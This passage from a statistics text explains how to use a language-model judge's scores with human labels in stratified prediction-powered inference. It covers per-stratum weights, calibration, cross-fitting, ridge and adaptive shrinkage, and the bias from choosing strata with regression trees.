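Putting whole strata into different folds is also valid, but it would usually be a poor choice for the company, because the judge that scored translation would never have trained on any translation.

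### Separate weights as a form of calibration

A judge whose scores have been calibrated to human labels within each stratum does not need separate weights $\lambda_h$. Suppose the company recalibrates its original judge with a different line in each stratum, $g_h(f) = a_h + b_h f$. The intercepts cancel, as they do for a single line, so applying plain PPI to the new scores within each stratum gives StratPPI with $\lambda_h = b_h$. On the company's coding tasks, the line turns a verdict of 1 into 0.95 and a verdict of 0 into 0.05, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.9. On advice, it turns both verdicts into 0.5, which is equivalent to a weight of zero.

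The calibration has to let the slope vary between strata. If only the intercepts vary, it has the same effect as a single λ.

### Weights fitted to few labels

Choosing $\lambda_h$ from the same labels used in the estimate adds a small bias, as with a single λ. With a large pool, the bias in stratum $h$ is $-\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\lambda_h,\bar f_{n_h})$. It is negligible with a few large strata, but with dozens of tiny ones the biases can add up if they have the same sign.

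If the judge is fixed, computing each fold's weights from the other folds removes this bias exactly. If the company also trains the judge, it has to compute the weights from held-out scores within the training folds, which takes another round of splitting and training. Using one set of weights for all the folds is simpler. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the large-sample distribution for a cross-fitted estimate with a single λ and no strata.

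Cross-fitting does not remove the noise in an estimated weight. If the weight comes from independent labels, the extra variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda_h)\operatorname{Var}_h(f)\left(\frac1{n_h}+\frac1{N_h}\right).$$

For a weight fitted to $m$ labels, this raises the stratum's variance by a fraction of roughly $1/m$. The increase is about 2.5% for the 40 translation labels, but at least 12% for a stratum with only eight labels for fitting the weight.

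Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tried to reduce this noise with ridge regression, which pulls the weight towards zero:

$$\hat\lambda_\alpha = \frac{\widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}(Y,f)}{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(f)+\alpha}.$$

They chose α by cross-validation and tested the method on more than 50,000 language-model answers that people had labeled as refusals or non-refusals. Each trial used a small number of human labels and 1,000 automatic ones. On one model's answers, PPI++ had up to 20% more error than human labels alone, while ridge regression had about 10% less. On another model's answers, both methods reduced the error by roughly 30%. They also tested larger samples on two research datasets. There, the advantage over human labels alone was greatest at around 20 labels, and ridge regression gradually became equivalent to PPI++ as the number of labels grew further.

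Eyre and Madras attribute the failures of PPI++ to low variance in the judge's scores. But their formula for the extra noise contains a term for the judge's squared average score, which should cancel because the same weight multiplies both averages of the scores. PPI++ more likely fails because, when a yes/no judge gives almost the same verdict every time, a small sample contains very few examples of the other verdict from which to estimate a slope.

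### Borrowing strength across strata

With several strata, the company can pull each weight towards a common value instead of zero. *Data enriched linear regression* (2013) does something similar for regressions on two datasets, with a penalty that moves continuously between separate fits and a single pooled one. Applied to the judge's weights, with common weight $\lambda_c$, the idea gives

$$\tilde\lambda_h = \frac{n_h\widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}_h(Y,f)+\alpha\lambda_c}{n_h\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}_h(f)+\alpha}.$$

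At α = 0, each stratum's weight is its own estimated slope, and as α grows, all the weights approach the common weight $\lambda_c$. For yes/no scores with variance 0.25 and α = 5, the weight for a stratum with 200 labels is 91% its own slope and 9% $\lambda_c$. The slope's share falls to 71% with 50 labels and 33% with ten. If translation had 50 labels and an estimated slope of 0.1, and $\lambda_c$ were 0.45, its weight would be 0.2.

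*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that choosing such a penalty by average performance can hide errors in a small group. Here a wrong weight would only make the translation estimate less precise, because the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen using other labels.

Shrinking the estimates themselves is riskier. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, study the problem of estimating many group averages at once. They run PPI++ in each group and then move the result towards the judge's average for that group:

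$$\hat\theta_h^{\text{PAS}} = \frac{\omega}{\omega+\sigma_h^2}\,\hat\theta_h+\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\omega+\sigma_h^2}\,\bar f_{N_h}.$$

Here $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the group's PPI++ estimate, so less precise estimates move further. They choose $\omega$ to minimise an unbiased estimate of the average squared error. They prove that as the number of groups grows, this average error is no larger than that of PPI++ or of the judge alone.

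On Amazon reviews, with labels for 20% of the items, they found these average squared errors, in thousandths:

| Method | Basic language model as judge | Fine-tuned model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Judge only | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ in each group | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Adaptive shrinkage | 8.5 | 3.3 |

These results are good for a table of group scores, but the method is unsuitable for the company's overall average. Suppose a judge scores 13 points too high in each of 20 equal strata, and each stratum has 20 labels with a per-label variance of 0.2. The shrinkage that minimises the average squared error moves each estimate 37% of the way towards the judge's score. This cuts the average squared error of the stratum estimates by 37%, but it also biases every estimate upwards by about 4.8 points, and averaging the strata does not remove a shared bias. The bias in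 the overall estimate would be more than twice the 2.2-point standard error of the unshrunk version.

### Strata chosen from the labels

Choosing strata by looking at the labels makes the interval too narrow, but the effect is small when the sample is large and only a few groupings are tried. If the company kept the best of 20 irrelevant two-way splits of its 400 labels, the estimated variance would be only about 1% too low. An automatic search can make the underestimate much larger.

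A regression tree is such a search. It repeatedly splits the labelled items, choosing each split to make the labels within groups as alike as possible, and predicts the average label of each final group. If the company trains a tree on a simple random sample and corrects it with the same labels, the result is the post-stratified human mean, with the tree's groups as strata.

An and colleagues' simulations therefore show what can happen when the same labels are used to choose the strata. Their trees had at least five labels in each group. Without cross-fitting, the estimated variance was about 80% too low when the true relation was linear, and nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 61% of the time, with either 200 or 1,000 labels. If the groups had been fixed in advance, estimating each group's average from five labels would explain a variance shortfall of about a third, so most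 of the shortfall came from using the labels to search for the groups. With cross-fitting, coverage was close to 95%.

The company can choose groups for each fold using only the labels in the other folds. But if it corrected separately in each new group, the fold's 80 held-out labels would have to cover every group. It is better to use the new groups as inputs to the judge and correct the judge within the original three strata. Choosing the groups is then part of training, so the proof of unbiasedness still applies.

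Cross-fitted groups can still fail to reduce error. In the linear setting with 200 labels, estimates using cross-fitted trees had about 3% more squared error than estimates from human labels alone. With 1,000 labels and a nonlinear relation, they had 58% less. Tuning the weight on the tree's predictions would limit the added error in cases like the first.
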